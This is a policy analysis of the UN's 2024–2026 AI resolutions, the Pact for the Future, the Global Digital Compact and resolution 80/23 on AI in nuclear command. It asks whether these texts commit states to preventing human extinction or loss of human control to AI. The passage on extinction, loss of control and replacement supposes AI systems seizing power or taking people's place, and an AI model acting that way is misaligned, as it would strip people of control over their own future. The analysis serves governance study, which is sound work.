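# Human survival and human control in the UN's AI resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations

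## What would count as a UN commitment to human survival or control

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations, and an expert panel appointed by the Secretary-General published a report on how the world should govern AI. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, so its resolutions come closer than most documents to a joint statement by the world's governments.

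In May 2023, before the UN adopted these texts, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Governments could respond to such a warning with a human-continuity commitment, an undertaking that humankind will survive and keep control of its own future. This commitment has two parts, and states could make either without the other. The survival part is an undertaking to prevent human extinction, or the replacement of human beings by AI. The control part is an undertaking that people, not AI systems, will keep the power to decide humankind's future.

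### The texts of 2024 and who wrote them

The series began on 21 March, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led the drafting and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law. The resolution is about sustainable development and covers only AI in the "non-military domain".

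China proposed the next resolution, 78/311, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Xinhua, China's state news agency, counted over 140 co-sponsors in *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

The experts' report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, after an interim version in December 2023. The 39 members of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote it. They served in a personal capacity, so the report gives their views, not those of any government.

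On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future in New York, the Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) as resolution 79/1. The Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations are the Pact's first and second annexes, so a single decision covered all three. Diplomats had negotiated them on separate tracks, each led by two states: Germany and Namibia for the Pact, Sweden and Zambia for the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands for the Declaration.

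The last of the General Assembly's four AI resolutions in 2024 dealt with military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea put forward the draft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it as the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. It was the only one of the four that went to a vote, with 159 states in favour, 2 against and 5 abstaining.

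### How such a text works

The United Nations Editorial Manual defines resolutions as "formal expressions of the opinion or will" of UN organs. Each resolution is a single, very long sentence with the Assembly as its subject. It begins with unnumbered preambular paragraphs, which open with participles such as "Recalling" or "Concerned" and give states' reasons. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, with present-tense verbs such as "Requests" or "Decides", and set out what states think or want done. The UN's guide for drafters, *Drafting Resolutions*, tolerates some looseness in the preamble but calls for clear, precise language in the operative part. If a danger appears only in the preamble, states have therefore given it as a reason for acting but have not yet promised to do anything about it.

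The September texts don't follow this grammar. In them "we", the heads of state and government, "resolve", "pledge" and "commit". Headings partly indicate the purpose of each statement instead. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the Declaration has a preamble, guiding principles, commitments and actions, in that order, and a sentence under "guiding principles" serves a different purpose from one under "commitments".

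In UN usage, consensus means adoption without a vote, and the process of reaching it shapes the wording. Delegates go through a draft passage by passage and put square brackets around any words they cannot agree on. On the next reading, they return only to the bracketed words and look for substitutes that everyone can accept. In its early years, the Assembly voted on every draft. Today, according to the same guide, delegations first hold informal consultations and give up some of the language to reach a compromise.

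A phrase stays in a consensus text only if no government is willing to break consensus over it. A missing phrase is harder to interpret, because one delegation may have blocked it or nobody may have proposed it. Consensus also doesn't mean that every state was satisfied. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the states that proposed a last-minute amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty, but the Assembly still adopted the Pact by consensus.

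None of these texts binds states as a treaty would. In the Institute of International Law's *The Elaboration of General Multilateral Conventions And of Non-contractual Instruments* (1987), a commission of international lawyers concluded that the UN Charter gives the General Assembly no power to enact binding rules for states in their relations with one another. The commission added that a resolution called a "declaration" has the same legal status as any other, although consensus adds to its authority. Any consequences for a state that breaks its word would be political.

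### The weight of a verb

A commitment in these texts is thus a political undertaking, and its verb is the first indication of its strength. The UN drafting guide ranks only a few verbs, from "Requests", which is neutral, through "Calls upon" and "Urges" to "Demands", which is the strongest and is rarely used. It does not rank several verbs that matter more here, so their order has to be inferred from what states do when they use them.

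- "Recognizes" puts a shared opinion on record. Nobody has to do anything.
- "Encourages" marks some conduct as welcome and leaves each state to please itself.
- "Calls upon" is a request to act.
- "Commits to", like "resolves to" and "pledges", is a promise about the speakers' own conduct.
- "Decides" settles a matter on the spot.

"Decides" is the strongest of these verbs only when it concerns the General Assembly's own work. States can decide there to set up a panel or hold a review, and the decision takes effect, but they cannot use such a decision to make any government keep AI systems under human control. They would express a commitment to human survival or control with "commit", and use "decide" to create the panels or reviews that would check on it.

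This scale is only a rough guide. Krzysztof Skubiszewski, who prepared the Institute of International Law's study of Assembly resolutions, wrote in its *Yearbook, Vol. 61, Part I* (1985) that the legal effect of operative words is "rather inconclusive". He pointed to a 1970 resolution on development that reads in places like a contract, though everyone knew from the outset that it was not one. His contrasting example is the 1963 resolution on outer space, which declared principles by which states "should" be guided. Skubiszewski reads "should", unlike "shall", as ruling out a legal obligation. Yet it was known at the time that the United States and the Soviet Union intended to abide by the principles, and many of them went into the Outer Space Treaty in 1967. The strength of a verb therefore doesn't reliably predict whether states will restrain themselves, but it does show how much they were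 prepared to promise at the time.

The strength of a commitment also depends on the words around the verb. A strong verb may have a modest object, as when the Assembly "resolves" to close digital divides in resolution 78/265. A qualifier may also leave the verb with little force. The most common qualifiers are "where appropriate" and "in line with national priorities".

### Extinction, loss of control and replacement

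Warnings about AI often run together outcomes that call for different promises.

Extinction means that no human beings are left. Loss of control means that people are alive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer decide where the world is going or reverse decisions already made. AI systems might seize that power, or governments and companies might hand it over task by task until no one can run anything important without AI. Replacement means that AI systems take the place of human beings. If they do it by killing people, replacement is a form of extinction. It could also happen peacefully over generations, as the human population shrinks and some people welcome AI systems as their successors.

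A promise to prevent one of extinction, replacement and loss of control does not necessarily cover the other two. Governments could keep a promise of survival alone even if AI systems kept people much as people keep animals in a reserve. A promise of control alone would still let people choose to be replaced, because control over their future includes the power to end it. Replacement therefore belongs with extinction in the survival part.

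Broad phrases cover less than they seem to. "Catastrophic harm" fits an engineered pandemic but is a poor description of a peaceful handover of control. "Existential risk" usually means a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humankind's prospects, which would include most of the above. But UN texts use the phrase without defining it, so each government can interpret it as it likes.

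### Why oversight of a system is not control of the future

The American delegate who introduced resolution 78/265 told the UN General Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Paragraph 6(k) of the resolution is narrower than this language of control. In it, the Assembly encourages states to promote human oversight, and gives as examples the review of automated decisions, human alternatives to automated systems, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions.

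Human oversight, in this sense, means people supervising, reviewing or correcting a particular AI system or its decisions. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, a clerk can review the decision, which is a worthwhile protection for the applicant. But if every bank, court, ministry and power grid had such software and such a clerk, the reviewers might still be approving thousands of decisions they had no time to understand, in institutions that could no longer function without the software. Overseeing each system separately might therefore not prevent humankind from losing control, because the loss would come from the systems' combined effect.

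Human control does not require people to oversee every automated decision. Nobody checks each message that a spam filter discards, but this doesn't weaken people's control over their future, because they can stop using the filter at any time.

Enough oversight might amount to human control if states required it for every consequential AI system, gave reviewers real power to stop a system, and made someone responsible for monitoring the systems as a whole. Paragraph 6(k) of the resolution asks states only to encourage the review of automated decisions, as one option among several. A commitment to human control would have to address who decides humankind's future. Adding more clauses about reviewing individual decisions, such as those on loans, would not do that.

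### Four questions for every text

Four questions separate a human-continuity commitment from language that merely resembles one.

1. Does the text name the danger, that is, extinction, loss of control or replacement, with AI as a possible cause?
2. Does it name humankind's survival, or humankind's control of its future, as the thing to protect?
3. Do states undertake to act, and with what verb?
4. Does it provide for follow-up, such as a report, a review or a body with the job of checking?

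Whether a text contains a commitment at all depends on what it protects and what governments undertake to do. The commitment plainly covers AI if the text names the danger, and otherwise covers it only by interpretation. Follow-up determines whether anyone could find out that a government had broken the commitment. The Institute of International Law also included implementing procedures among the features that help lawyers judge what kind of resolution they are reading, along with the intent of states, the wording and the extent of support.

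A commitment must address the danger that the text names. If states call AI an existential risk in a preamble and commit thirty paragraphs later to sharing data, they have not made a commitment about that risk. In a clause that clearly qualified, states would commit to preventing AI from ending or replacing humankind and to keeping decisions about humankind's future under human control, and would agree to report on their measures every two years.

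### UNESCO's Article 3

Two earlier declarations come closer than most to such a clause. The older is the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 1997. Under Article 3, present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with respect for human dignity, and must not undermine the nature and form of human life.

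Article 3 meets the survival test for what a commitment must protect, and few international texts do so as clearly. It protects humankind itself, whereas a typical UN text would protect development or rights. Its wording on the nature and form of human life even gives some basis for arguing against the replacement of humans, although the drafters were probably thinking of genetics, since the same UNESCO conference adopted a declaration on the human genome. Article 3 does not do the same for human control, because its main clause would be satisfied by a world in which people were well cared for but had no power. Article 2, on the freedom of future generations to choose their political, economic and social systems, comes closer to protecting control.

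Article 3 names no danger, but other parts of the Declaration partly make up for this. In the preamble, UNESCO's members describe the very existence of humankind as under threat, and under Article 6, scientific and technological progress should not compromise the preservation of the human species. Article 6 covers AI by inference, as it would any technology.

The article fails on the undertaking. Its subject is "present generations", which means everyone and so no government in particular, and its verb is "should strive". Skubiszewski's point about "should" applies here too, and "strive" weakens the undertaking further, because someone who tries and fails has still complied. For follow-up, the Declaration relies on states and others to promote its ideals through education and information, and on UNESCO to publicise the text. Neither provides a way to measure a state's conduct.

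The 1997 Declaration's later influence has been mostly through citations. UNESCO's members cited it at the start of their *Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change* (2017), and UN agencies later listed it among the precedents for their common principles on future generations, which appear in the International Environment Forum's *United Nations System*.

### The Bletchley Declaration

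The other comparison is with a text from outside the UN, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it at the summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023. New Zealand joined a year later.

This document states the danger much more plainly. The countries see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models, and they list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. This mostly meets the test of naming the danger, but falls short in two ways. The words "extinction", "existential" and "survival" do not appear in the document, so readers must judge whether "catastrophic" harm includes human extinction. And "issues of control" refers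 to AI systems that depart from what people intended them to do. Such a failure could be the start of humankind losing control of its future, but the countries did not say so.

The declaration does not commit its signatories to protecting human survival or control. The signatories want AI that is safe, "human-centric", trustworthy and "for the good of all". A government could agree to all of this without holding any view on whether humankind should continue or stay in charge.

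The countries use a strong verb, "resolve", for their commitments, but these are all commitments to cooperate. They resolve to work together, support a research network, keep up a dialogue, and intensify their cooperation so as to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced models. They mention preventing "issues of control" only once, in a sentence where they "encourage" relevant actors to be transparent about their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. "Encourage" is among the weaker verbs they could have used, and they are requesting openness about plans, not results.

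The declaration is stronger on follow-up than Article 3. It provides for further summits, with the next in 2024, and for shared scientific work on the risks, but it does not require countries to report what they have done at home.

Different governments made Article 3 and the Bletchley Declaration, 26 years apart and for different purposes, so the two should not be read as a single promise, even though they look complementary. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies at the time of Bletchley, was not a member of UNESCO in 1997.

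## The 2024 General Assembly resolutions on civilian and military AI

In December 2023, six weeks after the United States joined other countries at Bletchley in warning of catastrophic harm from AI, its diplomats circulated a draft General Assembly resolution on AI. They wanted all 193 member states to support it, a goal that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, called "crazily ambitious", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). The Assembly adopted the text without a vote in March 2024 as resolution 78/265, which does not include the Bletchley warning.

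### What "safe, secure and trustworthy" means

The preamble defines the resolution's central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", as non-military AI systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible and oriented towards sustainable development, and that respect human rights and international law. The definition covers a system's whole life, in eleven stages from "pre-design" to "decommissioning".

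None of these qualities requires that people be able to stop or correct a system. "Reliable" comes closest, but it means that a system behaves consistently, which it can do even if its operators cannot overrule it. "Human-centric" concerns whose interests count, and a system could put people's interests first while taking decisions away from them.

The non-military limit is part of the same definition, so on a strict reading it applies only where the full phrase appears. The list of risks and paragraph 5 refer only to "artificial intelligence systems", so one could argue that they cover military AI too, though that argument would be hard to win. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that she hoped the talks would be a model for later ones on the responsible military use of AI, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, from the UN Department of Economic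 and Social Affairs. That suggests the sponsors had left military AI for later talks.

The resolution's limit to non-military AI explains some of what is missing. It excludes weapons and military command, and with them several ways AI could help cause a catastrophe. It doesn't explain why loss of control is also missing. The resolution covers the most capable AI systems, which private companies build largely for civilian customers. It also covers the offices, markets and ministries where a gradual handover of decisions to AI would mostly take place.

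### The list of risks

The preamble has one paragraph on what could go wrong. In it, the UN General Assembly recognizes that the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI systems poses risks. It first lists harm to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and then wider digital divides, inequality, discrimination, damage to reliable information and violations of human rights. It adds only at the end that such conduct could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

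"Accidents" is the only word here that might cover extinction or loss of control, since an accident can be of any size. But states attributed every risk in the paragraph to improper or malicious conduct by people, such as omitting safeguards or breaching international law. The worry at Bletchley was partly about a different case, in which well-meaning developers produce a system that departs from what they intended.

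A government would find no guidance in the paragraph on this particular danger. The paragraph could be read to cover this danger, on the grounds that safeguards which fail were never "adequate", but on that reading it would cover every disaster AI could cause.

### Stopping, testing and overseeing AI systems

Paragraph 5 is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition. In it, the General Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be used without breaking international human rights law or that "pose undue risks" to people's rights.

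An inventive reader could apply this to both human extinction and the loss of human control. Extinction would end everyone's enjoyment of the right to life, so a system with a serious chance of causing it surely poses an undue risk. The Assembly recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the start of the resolution, and Article 21 of the Declaration requires that the will of the people be the basis of the authority of government. A government that in practice answered to AI systems would fail that standard.

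The paragraph is still much weaker than a commitment. The Assembly asks states to stop using such systems but not to prevent their development, and a system able to escape human control might cause harm while it is being built. No one is responsible for deciding which risks are undue. Human rights law also offers little protection against a peaceful replacement that people freely choose.

Paragraph 6 contains seventeen suggestions for governments. In its opening, which applies to all of them, the Assembly "encourages" states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. Three of the suggestions are relevant here.

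Paragraph 6(b) is about finding and reducing risks before anyone deploys a system. This is probably the resolution's most useful idea for a danger that might be irreversible, since tests after release could come too late. But 6(b) begins with "Encouraging", so the Assembly is encouraging states to encourage tests. The Assembly also wants the measures to "promote innovation".

Paragraph 6(k), on human oversight, applies to systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users". This wording suits a refused loan or a benefits claim, but it is poorly suited to an AI agent that runs a company's research or bargains with other AI agents, where there may be no end-user to notify and no single decision to review. The examples of oversight follow the words "such as, for example", and two of them, human alternatives and redress, apply only "where appropriate and relevant". A government could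 therefore ignore any one of them without departing from the text.

The phrase "advanced artificial intelligence systems" occurs only in paragraph 6(n), where the Assembly encourages information sharing "on mutually agreed terms" so that those involved can "identify, understand and act". At Bletchley, countries had resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced models. The wording is similar enough to suggest that someone carried it over from one text to the other, but the UN version leaves out the dangers described at Bletchley. It aims to maximize benefits while mitigating unnamed "potential risks", and developers may decline to share information if they dislike the terms.

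### The word "existential" in the ambassador's speech

Introducing the draft, Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that "Artificial intelligence poses existential, universal challenges," as quoted in SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The UN's meeting summary also records her speaking of "existential challenges", though the word "existential" does not appear in the draft.

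She seems to have used "existential" to mean "very serious", or perhaps to mean a threat to democracy, so the speech doesn't support the conclusion that the Americans saw a threat to human survival and other governments cut it from the text. In SC Media's quotation, her next sentence is about deepfakes and the integrity of political debates, and the UN summary also turns to the elections due that year. President Biden had been similarly vague the previous September, when he spoke to the Assembly of protecting citizens from "this most profound risk", as quoted in Tallahatchie News' *UN adopts resolution backing efforts ensure artificial intelligence safe*.

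The speech shows that the lead sponsor was willing to use the word in public, but not whether American drafters ever tried to put it in the resolution. Other governments agreed to the text, not the speech, so the speech is evidence only of what one state had in mind.

### Why development came first

Axios reported at the start of the negotiations that American officials wanted the UN to affirm that states would use AI in line with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Sullivan (2024) praised it in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* for promoting equitable access, managing risks, protecting privacy and guarding against misuse. These aims are broad and could have been organized around something other than development.

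The drafters probably built on the Sustainable Development Goals because they needed consensus. According to Tallahatchie News, more than 120 countries took part in the negotiations, including Russia, China and Cuba. Thomas-Greenfield said that "perhaps the most quietly radical aspect" of the resolution was the wide consensus behind it. The governments involved disagree about human rights, company power and who should run the internet, but all of them had accepted the goals in 2015, so reusing that wording left much less to argue about.

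Developing countries also make up most of the Assembly, and many of them feared that they would miss out on AI. The preamble mentions the "unique challenges" they face in keeping pace. A government whose citizens lack a good internet connection can already measure what they lose by being excluded from AI, while extinction can look like a speculative worry of the countries building the systems.

Sponsors introduced both 2024 resolutions on civilian AI under agenda item 13, which covers follow-up to UN conferences "in the economic, social and related fields". Questions about weapons go to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. This arrangement also has no natural place for a danger that is neither a development problem nor a weapon, such as loss of control to civilian AI.

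### China's resolution on capacity-building

Resolution 78/311, which the Assembly also adopted by consensus, is narrower. The Assembly states in the preamble that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes", a clearer exclusion than the one in the American resolution. States reused much of the American definition, including "human-centric" and "reliable", but left out privacy.

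They also kept the opening of the March resolution's sentence on risks, about "improper or malicious" design and use. They replaced the list that followed, which had included accidents and malicious actors, with the statement that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges". The new text does not mention human oversight.

The rest of the resolution covers practical help for poorer countries, such as training courses, joint laboratories, finance and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) presented this as AI that benefits humanity. The resolution's own phrase, "artificial intelligence for good for all", is about how to share the gains. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, read the resolution in much the same way, as a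 text about cooperation on capacity and about ethical and equitable AI.

China had commercial reasons too. In paragraph 6, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" and then attacked a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The two countries could support each other's resolutions because neither constrained their rivalry.

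That consensus has since broken down. In late November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the governance of civilian AI by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The plenary was due to consider it in December.

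Little in the draft looks new. It has thirteen paragraphs and again excludes military AI, and the passage on human rights that Kommersant quotes matches paragraph 5 of the American resolution almost word for word. The United States and the European Union still objected, and EconoTimes attributes the split to disagreement over the UN's role in discussions of AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by certain countries and corporations. Reusing accepted wording therefore no longer guarantees agreement, even on a text about development, and a clause on human survival would be harder to agree on.

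### Autonomous weapons and the Pact for the Future

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes them as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Assembly passed its first resolution on them, 78/241, in 2023. The concerns it recorded there were all about dangers that people pose to one another with new weapons: an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of such weapons to armed groups.

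The Assembly returned to the subject in December 2024, in resolution 79/62, and again in December 2025. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China and six other states abstained. In the resolution, the Assembly mostly leaves the matter to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms, and calls on them to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

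The Pact for the Future came between these resolutions. In Action 27, heads of state and government decide to "advance with urgency" the discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, "with the aim to develop an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. They also decide to "continue to assess" the risks and possible opportunities of military AI. Neither "human control" nor "human oversight" appears in the Action. Its heading names the opportunities of new technologies and only one kind of risk, their "misuse".

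Earlier drafts went further. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the final wording "significantly weaker" and blamed a small minority of states that included Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The coalition has an interest in the outcome, but its account fits the way consensus usually works. Leaders could all promise urgent discussions because doing so didn't commit them to any particular result.

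In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the treaty's review conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The states agreed instead to develop rules by 2028, four years after the 2024 promise of urgency, as reported in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia left it unclear whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's report of the same title (2026).

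### AI in the military domain

Military AI includes weapons that choose their own targets, but armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, move supplies and advise commanders. UNODA notes that governments had discussed these wider uses in smaller groups outside the UN before the General Assembly took them up in resolution 79/239 in 2024.

The General Assembly's resolution on military AI uses "responsible application" to mean "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" AI used in compliance with international law. Most of those adjectives come from the civilian resolution of March, which therefore partly served as the model Thomas-Greenfield had hoped for. The military resolution also keeps the civilian one's priorities. According to the UN's summary, states resolved to bridge the divides between countries in responsible military AI but only encouraged efforts to address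 the risks, which include miscalculation, escalation and an arms race. The summary does not mention that escalation could end in nuclear war.

In 2024, the First Committee approved the draft resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. In December 2025, the plenary adopted a successor resolution by 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel and the United States joining North Korea and Russia in opposition. According to the United Nations, the Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on a report by the Secretary-General and on possible next steps.

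The US delegation opposed even informal talks because it feared a step towards a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This objection has little to do with weapons, and a government that holds it would have at least as much reason to reject international rules for its AI companies.

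### AI in nuclear command

The phrase "human control" is most prominent in resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution is about AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks leaders use to receive warnings, consult one another and send orders. In the preamble, states worry that AI could reduce human control and shorten the time for decisions, and that flawed outputs could lead to "serious and catastrophic outcomes" such as an accidental nuclear strike. They also recall a 1978 Assembly document on preventing nuclear war so that "the survival of humankind is not endangered".

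In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands", its strongest verb, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. In paragraph 2, it urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform others of those policies voluntarily. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

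Mennesson and Harjani (2026) observe in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

Yet some of the states that withheld support had already accepted much of the principle. The resolution's preamble cites a November 2024 affirmation by China and the United States that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and a long-standing policy of France and the United Kingdom to keep "human control and involvement" in critical actions. Three of these four governments voted against the resolution, and the fourth abstained.

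The resolution's breadth may be part of the explanation. China and the United States spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly demanded human control of entire systems, including early warning and communications, where automation is clearly useful to armed forces. The Assembly also tied this demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which the resolution calls for in its first line. A government can believe that only a person should order a nuclear strike and still refuse to let other states decide how that principle applies to its computer systems.

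### Word counts and the four questions

The table shows how often seven key terms occur in the full text of four of these documents. The count for resolution 78/265 comes from A/78/L.49, the draft that the Assembly adopted.

| Term | 78/265 | 78/311 | Pact, Actions 25 and 27 | 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
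| survival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| human control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| human oversight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| future generations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The civilian resolutions do not describe the end of humankind in other words that a count of terms would miss. Neither contains "humanity" or "humankind", and both deal throughout with countries, users, groups in vulnerable situations and individual people. In resolution 80/23, "oversight" occurs only in the phrase "human control and oversight".

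The Pact's Action 25 shows that counting terms alone can mislead. It contains none of the seven terms and does not mention AI, but it comes close to a commitment to protect human survival from nuclear war. In it, world leaders declare that a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind" and decide to "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war". The chapter opens with their concern that such a war "could pose an existential threat to humanity".

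Here are the answers to the four questions, on the danger, the thing to protect, the undertaking and the follow-up.

| Text | Danger | Thing to protect | Undertaking | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 | Harm to development and rights; accidents; malicious actors | Development and human rights | "Resolves" to bridge digital divides; "encourages" safeguards | UN agencies to report on progress; no review of states |
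| 78/311 | Unspecified "risks and challenges" | Fair access to AI | "Resolves" to bridge digital divides | Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties |
| Pact, Action 25 | Nuclear war | Humankind | "Decide" to take all possible steps to prevent it | None in the Action |
| Pact, Action 27 | Misuse of new technologies | International peace and security | "Decide" to advance talks and assess risks | Secretary-General's reports on technology |
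| 80/23 | Nuclear use through AI error or loss of human control | Survival of humankind; human control of nuclear command | "Demands" human control; "urges" national policies | Agenda item in 2026; voluntary information |

The civilian resolutions fail on the first two questions, so the strength of their verbs hardly matters. A government could in good faith use paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265 to argue from human rights to human survival, but that would be an interpretation of a request, and no other state would have to agree.

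Resolution 80/23 is strongest in describing the danger and what to protect, although it covers only one route to disaster. It is weakest as a commitment. It uses a strong word, "demands", but to direct others, whereas a human-continuity commitment is a promise by states about their own conduct. Most of the 118 states that supported the resolution could therefore comply without doing anything.

In Action 25, by contrast, the nuclear-armed states joined the consensus and made their own promise about a danger to all humankind. Action 25 shows that states can adopt such a promise by consensus when they have lived with a danger for decades. Neither of the 2024 civilian resolutions contains an equivalent promise about AI.

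### Control over force and control over the future

If every government fully complied with resolution 80/23, no AI system could start a nuclear war on its own. But those governments could still let AI systems set their budgets, run their research and design the next generation of AI, until no official understood enough to change course and people had lost control of nearly everything except nuclear weapons.

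The two kinds of control also differ in who must hold control. One president with sole authority over a nuclear arsenal satisfies a demand for human control of nuclear weapons. Humankind's control of its future belongs to people in general, so a dictator who kept AI under control would meet only the narrower standard, because most people would have no say.

Despite its wording, resolution 80/23 has more to do with human survival than with human control of the future. The human in the chain of command is there to prevent an accidental nuclear war, one of the ways AI might contribute to human extinction. Rules on autonomous weapons have even less to do with control of the future, though there is good reason to have them, because they would protect soldiers and civilians from particular attacks and keep someone answerable for those attacks.

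The military texts could still help anyone drafting a broader commitment. Their most valuable idea is the reserved decision, which states refuse to give to a machine however well it performs. Paragraph 6(k) of the American resolution assumes that AI will make the decision and that a person may review it later, whereas under resolution 80/23 AI should not initiate the decision at all. Drafters of a civilian clause could list other reserved decisions, such as suspending a constitution or releasing a system able to build its own successors.

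The affirmation by China and the United States is a short statement on one decision, and it came from two of the states able to break it. Neither voted for the Assembly's version, which was longer and covered far more. A control commitment that began with a few grave decisions might therefore attract the governments that matter most, but it would leave gradual loss of control for later.

Weapons law is a limited precedent for civilian AI. Governments already accept that commanders must answer for the attacks they order, so a rule about human control of force extends an existing duty, but no such duty covers the gradual handover of civilian decisions to AI.

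## The Global Digital Compact and the opening of the Pact for the Future

The word "existential" appears in the second paragraph of the Pact for the Future but not in the General Assembly's civilian AI resolutions. In that paragraph, heads of state and government say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", but they don't name AI. They deal with AI at length in the Pact's first annex, the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital policy from broadband prices to data protection. In the Compact, they recognize that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

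The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact together by consensus. Neither text counts AI among the existential risks, though two paragraphs in the middle of the Pact come close. A clause doing so would have shown that no government was willing to block it.

### From "existential risks" to the Compact

Leaders use "existential" only twice in the 84 paragraphs of the Pact proper, once about nuclear war (paragraph 32) and once without naming a cause (paragraph 2). In paragraph 64, on reforming global institutions, they also refer to challenges that "could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity", again without an example.

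The Pact's opening presents technology only as a source of hope. In paragraph 3, immediately after the passage on existential risks, leaders list science, technology and innovation among the advances that could bring a better future.

The Pact's earliest version, the zero draft, was less one-sided. Germany and Namibia circulated it in January 2024, after consultations and more than 80 written submissions, according to IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks* (2024). Its list of things that make people suffer ends with "the adverse impacts of technology", and the next sentence is about "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The draft also states that technology could deliver a better future if "properly managed".

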